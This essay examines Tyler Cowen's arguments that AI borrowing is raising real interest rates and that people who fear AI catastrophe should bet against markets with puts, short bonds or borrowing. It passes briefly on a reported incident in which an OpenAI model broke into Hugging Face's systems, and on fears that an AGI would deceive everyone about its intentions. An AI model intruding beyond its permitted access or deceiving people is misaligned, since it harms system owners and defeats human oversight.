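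Investors might also have waited for the Federal Reserve to tell them what budget and AI news meant for interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch considered this because earlier research had found that most of the decline in long-term yields before 2020 happened in the days around the Fed's meetings. Since 2020, yields have risen overall but fallen around the meetings, so this doesn't explain the recent increase.

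Event studies of model releases are an especially weak test of Cowen's forecast, which depends on heavy business investment. Investors learn something from a new model about what AI can do, but very little about how much money Amazon or Meta will need next year. They learn that from the companies' spending plans, which neither study used as events.

Federal Reserve policymakers also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Governor Michael Barr, who expects AI to increase investment and reduce saving, and who has modestly raised his estimate of the neutral rate because of higher productivity. Chair Kevin Warsh argues that AI holds down costs and inflation. If he is right, the Fed can keep rates lower for some time without overheating the economy.

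### Deficits or data centres?

The more direct evidence for Cowen's mechanism is how much AI companies have borrowed. According to Robertson, companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August 2026, about twice as much as in the whole of 2025. Vivek Paul, an investment strategist at BlackRock, described "a competition for capital" that was relatively unprecedented in recent times.

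Yasmin (2026), in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, reported a more optimistic explanation from Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank. He suggested that bond investors may be anticipating faster productivity growth from this investment, an idea he thought was getting too little attention. He offered it as one interpretation and gave no test to separate it from the effect of the borrowing.

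Governments borrow far more than AI companies do. The US deficit was on course for about $1.9 trillion in 2026, more than five times what the technology companies would raise if they kept up their pace. But a large deficit that investors already expected can't explain why yields rose in 2026. AI companies' borrowing could help explain the rise because it grew very quickly that year. Budget worries can also grow quickly, if investors change their minds about whether politicians will ever reduce the deficit.

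Robin Brooks, an economist who blames deficits for high long-term yields, used a fall in AI shares in early November 2026 to test the two explanations. Investors had become worried that governments would make it harder to get permission for data centres. If AI investment was holding long-term yields up, he argued, they should have fallen with the shares. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) looked at the nominal yield on a ten-year loan that starts ten years from now, which investors can work out from the prices of 10-year and 20-year bonds. That yield didn't fall that week, although 2-year and 10-year yields did.

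Brooks concluded that long-term yields are high because investors want compensation for the risk in American public finances. He noted that companies are borrowing far less, relative to what they save, than they did during the technology boom of the early 2000s, while government borrowing is large by historical standards.

His test is informal and covers one week, which also included midterm elections and a surprisingly strong jobs report. The yields that fell are also the ones that a building boom over the next decade should affect most. Rates on loans that start in 2036 are a better test of Cowen's claim that rates will stay high for several decades than of whether today's data centres are pushing rates up. One quiet week is also weak evidence because yields could move a lot within days. EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) reported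 that the 10-year real yield rose from 2.63% on November 6 to 2.92% on November 16.

Evidence on 10-year yields also counts against Brooks. If investors are worried about government debt, the extra return they demand for holding long-term bonds should rise. EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) reported economist Tom Lawler's comparison of three models that separate this extra return from expected short-term rates. In all three, higher expected short-term rates accounted for much of the 2026 increase in 10-year nominal yields, though the role of the extra return differed between models.

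Investors might expect higher short-term rates because AI is raising the neutral rate or because the Federal Reserve is about to tighten policy. The 2-year nominal yield rose by 1.34 points over the year to December 2, more than the 10-year yield, which suggests that near-term monetary policy is an important part of the explanation. But it doesn't fully explain the rise since 2023. Based on a rough calculation from the 10-year and 30-year real yields, investors could lock in a real rate of about 3.5% for the twenty years starting in late 2036. In January 2023, they could lock in about 1.5% for the twenty years starting in January 2033. A few years of tight policy would hardly affect rates that far ahead, so either investors expect lasting changes in the economy or they want much more compensation for risk.

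### What does Cowen make of high share prices?

In a September 2025 column for The Free Press, which he excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *What are the markets telling us?*, Cowen argued that lower corporate taxes, not just AI, had raised share prices. Donald Trump had cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% in his first term, and the 2025 tax law let companies deduct their investments faster. Cowen added that taxpayers would eventually have to cover the cost, and so were paying for some of the rise in share prices.

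The cut in the main corporate tax rate lets a company keep 79 cents of each dollar of profit rather than 65, about a fifth more. By 2025 investors had known about this substantial gain for years, so it helps explain why valuations are higher than a decade ago but explains much less of the increase since 2023.

Tax cuts are also an alternative to Cowen's own explanation for interest rates. A tax cut funded by government borrowing increases both after-tax profits and the deficit, so it could raise share prices and real yields at the same time. Higher real yields normally make shares less attractive, but a rise in both doesn't necessarily mean that investors expect AI to bring much larger profits.

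In *Is AI a Bubble?*, published in November, Cowen (2025) called it premature to write off AI share prices as a bubble. He pointed out that Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway had just spent $4.3 billion on shares in Alphabet, Google's parent. The purchase shows that at least one famously cautious company did not think Alphabet was overpriced. But Alphabet also has a very profitable advertising business, so the purchase is weak evidence about companies that depend entirely on AI.

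In July 2026, Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that invests in AI, lost $35 billion in two weeks. Cowen wrote in The Free Press in August that he did not find this particularly worrying. He accepted that AI might be a bubble and that one or more of the big AI companies might go bankrupt, since most are spending billions before the revenue has arrived. But he expected the technology to keep advancing. Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com bubble burst, and builders kept putting up homes after the housing bubble.

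The historical comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks a crash would prove AI useless. Many early internet investors were right that the technology would matter but still lost their money because they paid too much or chose the wrong companies. Cowen can without contradiction treat prices as the best available forecast and still expect some of them to be badly wrong, a distinction he insisted on in his September 2025 post. But the comparison also implies that a boom or a crash in AI shares is weak evidence about when transformative AI will arrive.

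### Was Cowen's 2024 forecast right?

Real interest rates have risen since March 2024, when Cowen published his forecast that they would. That month, the 10-year real yield averaged 1.90% and the 30-year real yield averaged 2.09%. By December 2, 2026, the 10-year yield had risen by 1.0 percentage points and the 30-year yield by 1.2.

The forecast looked much weaker until recently. The 10-year real yield was only 2.04% in May 2026, so nearly all of its rise since the forecast took place in about six months. AI companies borrowed at a record pace during that time, which fits his explanation. But investors were also preparing for the Federal Reserve to raise rates, and the American deficit remained very large. Econbrowser's *Whither Real Rates?* also predicted high real rates, but attributed them to government borrowing, slowing growth and a loss of confidence in policy, and did not mention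 AI.

It is plausible but not established that AI borrowing has pushed real yields up in 2026. Several professional investors believe it has, but nobody has measured how much of the increase it explains. The event studies neither support nor refute Cowen, because they test the wrong kind of news and stop before 2026. A better test would come if AI companies cut their borrowing sharply while government deficits stayed large. If real yields then fell and stayed down, Cowen would have a much stronger case.

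## Should people who fear an AI catastrophe bet against the stock market?

Cowen asks people who fear an AI catastrophe whether they have bet against the stock market. If AI is going to do enormous damage, he argues, shares should fall before the worst happens, and anyone who foresees this can profit. Few of these people make the bet, and he takes this as a sign that they don't fully believe their own warnings.

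The traditional way to bet against a share is to short it. A trader borrows a share, sells it for $100 and later buys one back to return to the lender. If the price has fallen to $60, the trader keeps $40, less a fee for the loan. If it has risen to $300, the trader loses $200, and the potential loss is unlimited because the price has no upper limit. The broker can also demand more cash as the price rises, so a trader who is right about an eventual crash can run out of money before it happens.

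A put option is safer because its owner can never lose more than the option cost. It gives the owner the right to sell at a fixed price until a set date. If a share index stands at 100, a put with a fixed price of 60 is "out of the money", because the owner could sell for more on the market. Such puts are cheap, but each one is worth 10 if the index falls to 50.

### From shorting the market to buying puts

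Cowen had evidently been asking his question for some time when he wrote about it in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (October 2024). Many people at a conference in Berkeley had told him that the end would come as a complete surprise, because an AGI would deceive everyone about its intentions. He suggested that they short some markets or "go long volatility", which means buying assets that gain when prices swing widely, and send the profits to Somalia to relieve suffering in the years that remained.

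Cowen returned to the subject the same month in Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024). He admired how quickly effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can, master new subjects, but he had never met one who understood finance equally well. He listed ten answers he hears from them and called them "first-order wrong". He allowed that better versions might exist, but said people were using these to dismiss the question.

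Cowen revived the challenge in August 2026, after an OpenAI model broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Marginal Revolution's *Act like it is science* (2026), he asked worried people how they would measure the extra cybersecurity costs, how large they expected those costs to be, and which "stocks or other assets" they had shorted. Anyone with a low enough estimate could answer "zero" to the last question, and Cowen said he would, because he expected some costs but also positive returns on shares.

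The writer Tom Chivers objected that shorting the market would be a terrible idea in an enormous economic boom, which was his median expectation, and pointless if AI killed everyone, which he saw as a real risk. Cowen quoted him in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* and replied that Chivers could spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on far out-of-the-money puts and keep the rest of his portfolio in shares.

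This is a much smaller bet than "short the market" suggests. Someone who follows the advice still gains overall when shares rise. Cowen is reluctant to see anyone bet their whole portfolio on a fall, and cited the trader Victor Niederhoffer's view that investors should never do so. He had already recommended puts in an addendum to the 2024 list, though he added that a real pessimist should also borrow to buy more of them.

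| Answer on Cowen's list | His reply, where he gave one |
|---|---|
| Why should I have to gamble? | For someone with these fears, it is hedging |
| My friends and I made money on Nvidia | Long positions prove little |
| I don't know how to short, or amateurs shouldn't | Study finance, or ask an AI |
| Did the stock market predict Hitler and the war? | None |
| How can I collect if the world ends suddenly? | Investors will take fright before the end |
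| I don't know when the world will end | Keep buying puts with a small part of your wealth |
| I can earn more by owning Nvidia | Long positions prove little |
| I'm not buying shares | None |
| What do I need money for if the world is ending? | Use the profits to relieve suffering first |
| If the world doesn't end, things will be great | Buy puts and keep the rest in shares |

Some of these replies come from the 2026 post. In 2024 Cowen mostly left readers to find the mistakes themselves, with a chatbot's help if needed.

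### Would shares fall before the end?

People who bet against the market as Cowen proposes could collect before an extinction. He thinks many of the bad scenarios, and perhaps almost all, pass through a period of great alarm. A put option gains value as soon as investors become afraid, so its owner can sell it before the crash ends. When a member of the Effective Altruism Forum told the chatbot Claude that nobody can collect on a bet after extinction, it gave much the same reply.

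Cowen has another argument for people who insist that there will be no warning. If shares won't fall even partly in advance, he wrote in 2024, then nothing that happens in the meantime will persuade any more investors of the danger. He considered this a strange thing for people to predict about their own ideas, because if twenty more years of evidence would convince nobody else, it is hard to see why they are convinced now.

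That is a fair question for anyone who expects the evidence to build up slowly, but share prices can rise even as investors become more afraid of extinction. Suppose investors raise their estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone before a company pays out its profits from 1% to 10%. That alone cuts the value of the shares by about 9%. If the same news makes them expect profits to be 20% higher if humanity survives, the shares still end up about 9% more expensive. People who had bought puts because they feared extinction would have lost money, even though their fear had spread.

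The Hugging Face incident was a visible warning and a small test of both sides. Major cybersecurity companies lost 8% to 10% of their combined value in the days after the news, then recovered most of it by early September, according to figures from the chatbot GPT Pro that Cowen quoted on Marginal Revolution. But a fund that tracks the whole American market gained 7.3% between May 1 and September 3, a period that includes the incident, so a far out-of-the-money put on that market would have paid nothing.

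### What is the put worth?

Suppose a put costs $5,000 and pays $100,000 if shares halve within a year. It breaks even if the chance of that is 5%.

Suppose someone sees a 10% risk of extinction over the next decade and a one-in-five chance that, if extinction happens, such a crash would come first. The chance of both is 2% over the decade, or about 0.2% a year, so the put's expected payout from these crashes is about $200 a year. For someone who sees a 10% chance of a crash every year, the expected payout is $10,000 a year, so that person should buy the put, as Cowen suggests. The first person has no reason to buy it, despite also being worried about AI.

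The put is worth more than $200, because shares can also halve for reasons unrelated to AI. If protection against these ordinary crashes is worth $4,000 a year, and the other $1,000 of the price is the seller's reward for taking the risk, then AI has to add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a crash before the put is worth its price. That takes a 50% risk of extinction over the decade if one in five paths to extinction includes a crash, or a 12.5% risk if four in five do.

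AI could also cause a crash that people survive. If such crashes are four times as likely as ones that lead to extinction, the $200 becomes $1,000, and even the first person breaks even. Cowen's advice to people with moderate fears therefore depends on how many bad scenarios include a visible crisis. He says many do but gives no number.

People often buy insurance that loses money on average, because it pays out when they most need the money. With logarithmic utility, if a crash would halve someone's spending, each dollar paid out in the crash is worth twice as much to them. That lowers the break-even chance of a crash from 5% to about 2.5%, provided the payout is small compared with their wealth. But everyone who owns shares would like protection against a crash, and the price already reflects their demand. People who fear AI have reason to buy more protection than others only if an AI crash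 is more likely than others think, or would hurt them more than it would hurt others. The second condition applies to anyone who works at an AI company and is paid partly in its shares.

A bet on a crash can be profitable on average even if the date is unknown. Someone certain that shares will halve once in the next 20 years, but with no idea when, would spend an average of $52,500 to collect $100,000. If the odds of a crash in that time were only even, they would spend an average of about $76,000 for an expected payout of $50,000. The date is equally uncertain in both cases, so the lower chance of a crash makes the second trade bad.

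Finding a suitable investment is harder in practice. The forum member asked Claude for a hedge against a 10% chance of disaster 4 to 20 years away, but Claude found nothing suitable. One fund that bets on volatility had lost about 90% of its value in roughly five years. By September 2026, Cowen had also given up on the VIX, the standard index of expected volatility, as an indicator of AI risk. A buyer who had started with the $5,000 put in October 2024 would have spent $10,000 over two years and received nothing, as usually happens with fire insurance.

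Profits from puts would still have some use if they arrived before the catastrophe. Jakob's point that winning bets pay out when money is worthless applies to a bet on the catastrophe itself, whereas puts pay out earlier, when the market crashes. Claude also suggested that the profits could fund efforts to prevent the worst outcomes, which would require the crash to come years rather than weeks before the catastrophe. Someone who thinks safety research can still reduce the risk might do more good by donating the $5,000 now.

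### The case for owning shares instead

The most direct reply to Cowen is that people who fear AI believe it will be extremely powerful, which is a reason to buy shares. Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, reported in September that people worried about AI safety had mostly given him bullish advice. Buying Nvidia had paid off well, and taking a job at the AI company Anthropic for the shares would have too. Some recommended out-of-the-money calls on index funds, which give the right to buy at a fixed price above the current one and would pay only if the market rose a great deal.

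Yglesias divided the safety view into two claims, that AI will transform the world and that this carries a real chance of human extinction. The second claim matters for policy, but he thought the first dominates any investment decision. For an investor, he argued, the opposite of the safety view is that AI is a bubble.

This also makes puts less attractive to worried people than the earlier example suggests. The economist Laurence Kotlikoff warned of a crash in *Ok to Panic Re an AI/Stock Market Crash?* (2026), published on November 1, when the Nasdaq index had fallen 8% from its October peak. Puts will pay well if AI companies turn out to be worth far less than investors think, but people who expect AI to transform the economy consider that kind of crash unlikely. They might value the puts' payoff in ordinary crashes at $3,000 where other investors value it at $4,000, and their fear of catastrophe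 would have to make up the $1,000 difference.

Cowen answers that long positions are easy bets. Someone who buys shares because they expect transformative AI will still earn a normal return for the risk if they are wrong, so buying them is weak evidence of what they believe. That argument holds for an index fund, but much less for the calls Yglesias described, which expire worthless unless shares soar. People who buy those calls risk losing money on an unusual belief, but they are betting that AI will be powerful, and Cowen wants to know whether they think it will be disastrous. Yglesias found it a little embarrassing that the safety view isn't easier to tell apart from optimism.

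A more formal case for owning shares appeared in November 2024 on the blog Model Thinking, and *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reproduces part of it. In the model, an investor divides their savings among a safe bond, an AI share and a share in some other business. A higher chance of doom makes the investor care less about the future, so they save less but divide their savings in the same proportions. With logarithmic utility and 1% impatience, for example, an investor would spend about 1% of their wealth each year, and adding a 5% yearly chance of death would raise that to about 6%.

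The result follows from the assumption, which Cowen would reject, that the average return and riskiness of shares stay constant over time. The model therefore leaves out the possibility that shares crash shortly before the catastrophe. The result is a good answer to someone who thinks fear of death alone is a reason to short the market, but not to someone who expects a visible crisis first.

### Borrowing, or betting against bonds

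On September 16, a few days after the Yglesias column, Cowen (2026) linked without comment in *Wednesday assorted links* to an X user's argument that in an all-or-nothing scenario "bond interest rates would go to the moon". The user reasoned that nobody would lend at 5% if the only possibilities were not being repaid and watching shares soar. Cowen's link begins with Yglesias's username but leads to a different account, so the post appears to be someone else's reply to Yglesias.

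The reply restates the 2023 argument of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish in a sentence. It is a reasonable objection to anyone who thinks investors in general already expect such a scenario, but Yglesias was describing what a minority believes. If that minority is right and bond investors haven't noticed, its members can take advantage of low rates. They can borrow cheaply and spend the money now, for example on AI safety work, or short long-term bonds and wait for rates to rise.

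Chow and colleagues recommended those trades to people with short AI timelines, and they suit Chivers's view better than shorting shares. A boom that raised both profits and interest rates could ruin someone who had shorted shares, but someone who had shorted bonds would gain. For example, an inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment of $100 in 30 years is worth about $38 at the real yield of 3.28% on December 2, 2026. If the yield rose by three points, roughly what the 2023 model predicted for Cotra's timeline, the bond would be worth about $16, and someone who had shorted it would gain about $22.

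The bond trade has also done better so far than betting against stocks. A bond of this kind lost about a third of its inflation-adjusted value between January 2023 and December 2026 as yields rose, whatever the reason. American stocks roughly doubled between January 2023 and September 2026.

A short position in bonds could lose money in the sudden crisis that Cowen has in mind, because frightened investors usually rush into government bonds, which pushes yields down. Puts would pay off in that crisis, so someone who fears a crash but expects a boom might want a few of them as well.

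Someone who borrows and spends the money doesn't run that risk. Under the 2023 rule, with 1% impatience, 2% growth and logarithmic utility, someone who puts the yearly chance of extinction at 5% should be willing to borrow at real rates up to about 8%. Real rates are still well below that, so borrowing remains attractive to the few people who can get a large long-term loan, though less so than in 2023. Cowen's August request covered any asset, so a short position in bonds would count as an answer.

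### Sincerity and the size of the risk

Cowen suspects that people don't buy puts because, deep down, they sense that AI "really won't be that bad after all". Chivers's stated beliefs don't support this, because someone who expects a boom and sees a modest chance of sudden extinction can reasonably decline the put in the example.

The challenge is harder to dismiss for some of the people Cowen quoted in a Free Press column about the Hugging Face incident. One commentator was worried about a "full-blown AI takeover within months". Anyone who thinks that likely, and expects other people to notice it coming, should consider a one-year put cheap. Nate Soares, co-author of a bestselling book on AI doom, wrote that the incident might be the last warning. If it is, there may be no later alarm to push stocks down and make a put profitable, so not owning one would be consistent with what he wrote.

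People can also act on their fears in ways that wouldn't show up in a list of short positions. They can spend more now, stop paying into a pension or give up a career to work on AI safety. Any of these may cost them more than $5,000 a year.

None of this affects how likely a catastrophe is, and a person who fears AI but owns no puts may be a hypocrite and still be right about the danger. Cowen judges the size of the risk by market prices, which he wrote in 2024 gave "zero support" to predictions of doom. In September 2026 he asked worried people to choose the prices they thought would show the danger. He offered the fall in cybersecurity shares as a rough measure, and suggested it would have been much larger if AI were about to do truly terrible things.

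That fall is hard to interpret, since more dangerous AI makes existing defences less valuable but also increases demand for new ones. Cowen then looked at insurers, again using figures from GPT Pro. A fund of American insurance companies rose 12.0% between May 1 and September 3, compared with 7.3% for the market as a whole. Insurers would suffer badly in a run of costly disasters that people survived, so this is some evidence that investors did not expect one soon. But insurers keep much of their money in bonds and earn more on new ones when yields rise, as yields did that summer. Insurers' share prices are also little evidence about the risk of extinction, because insurers would face no claims afterwards.
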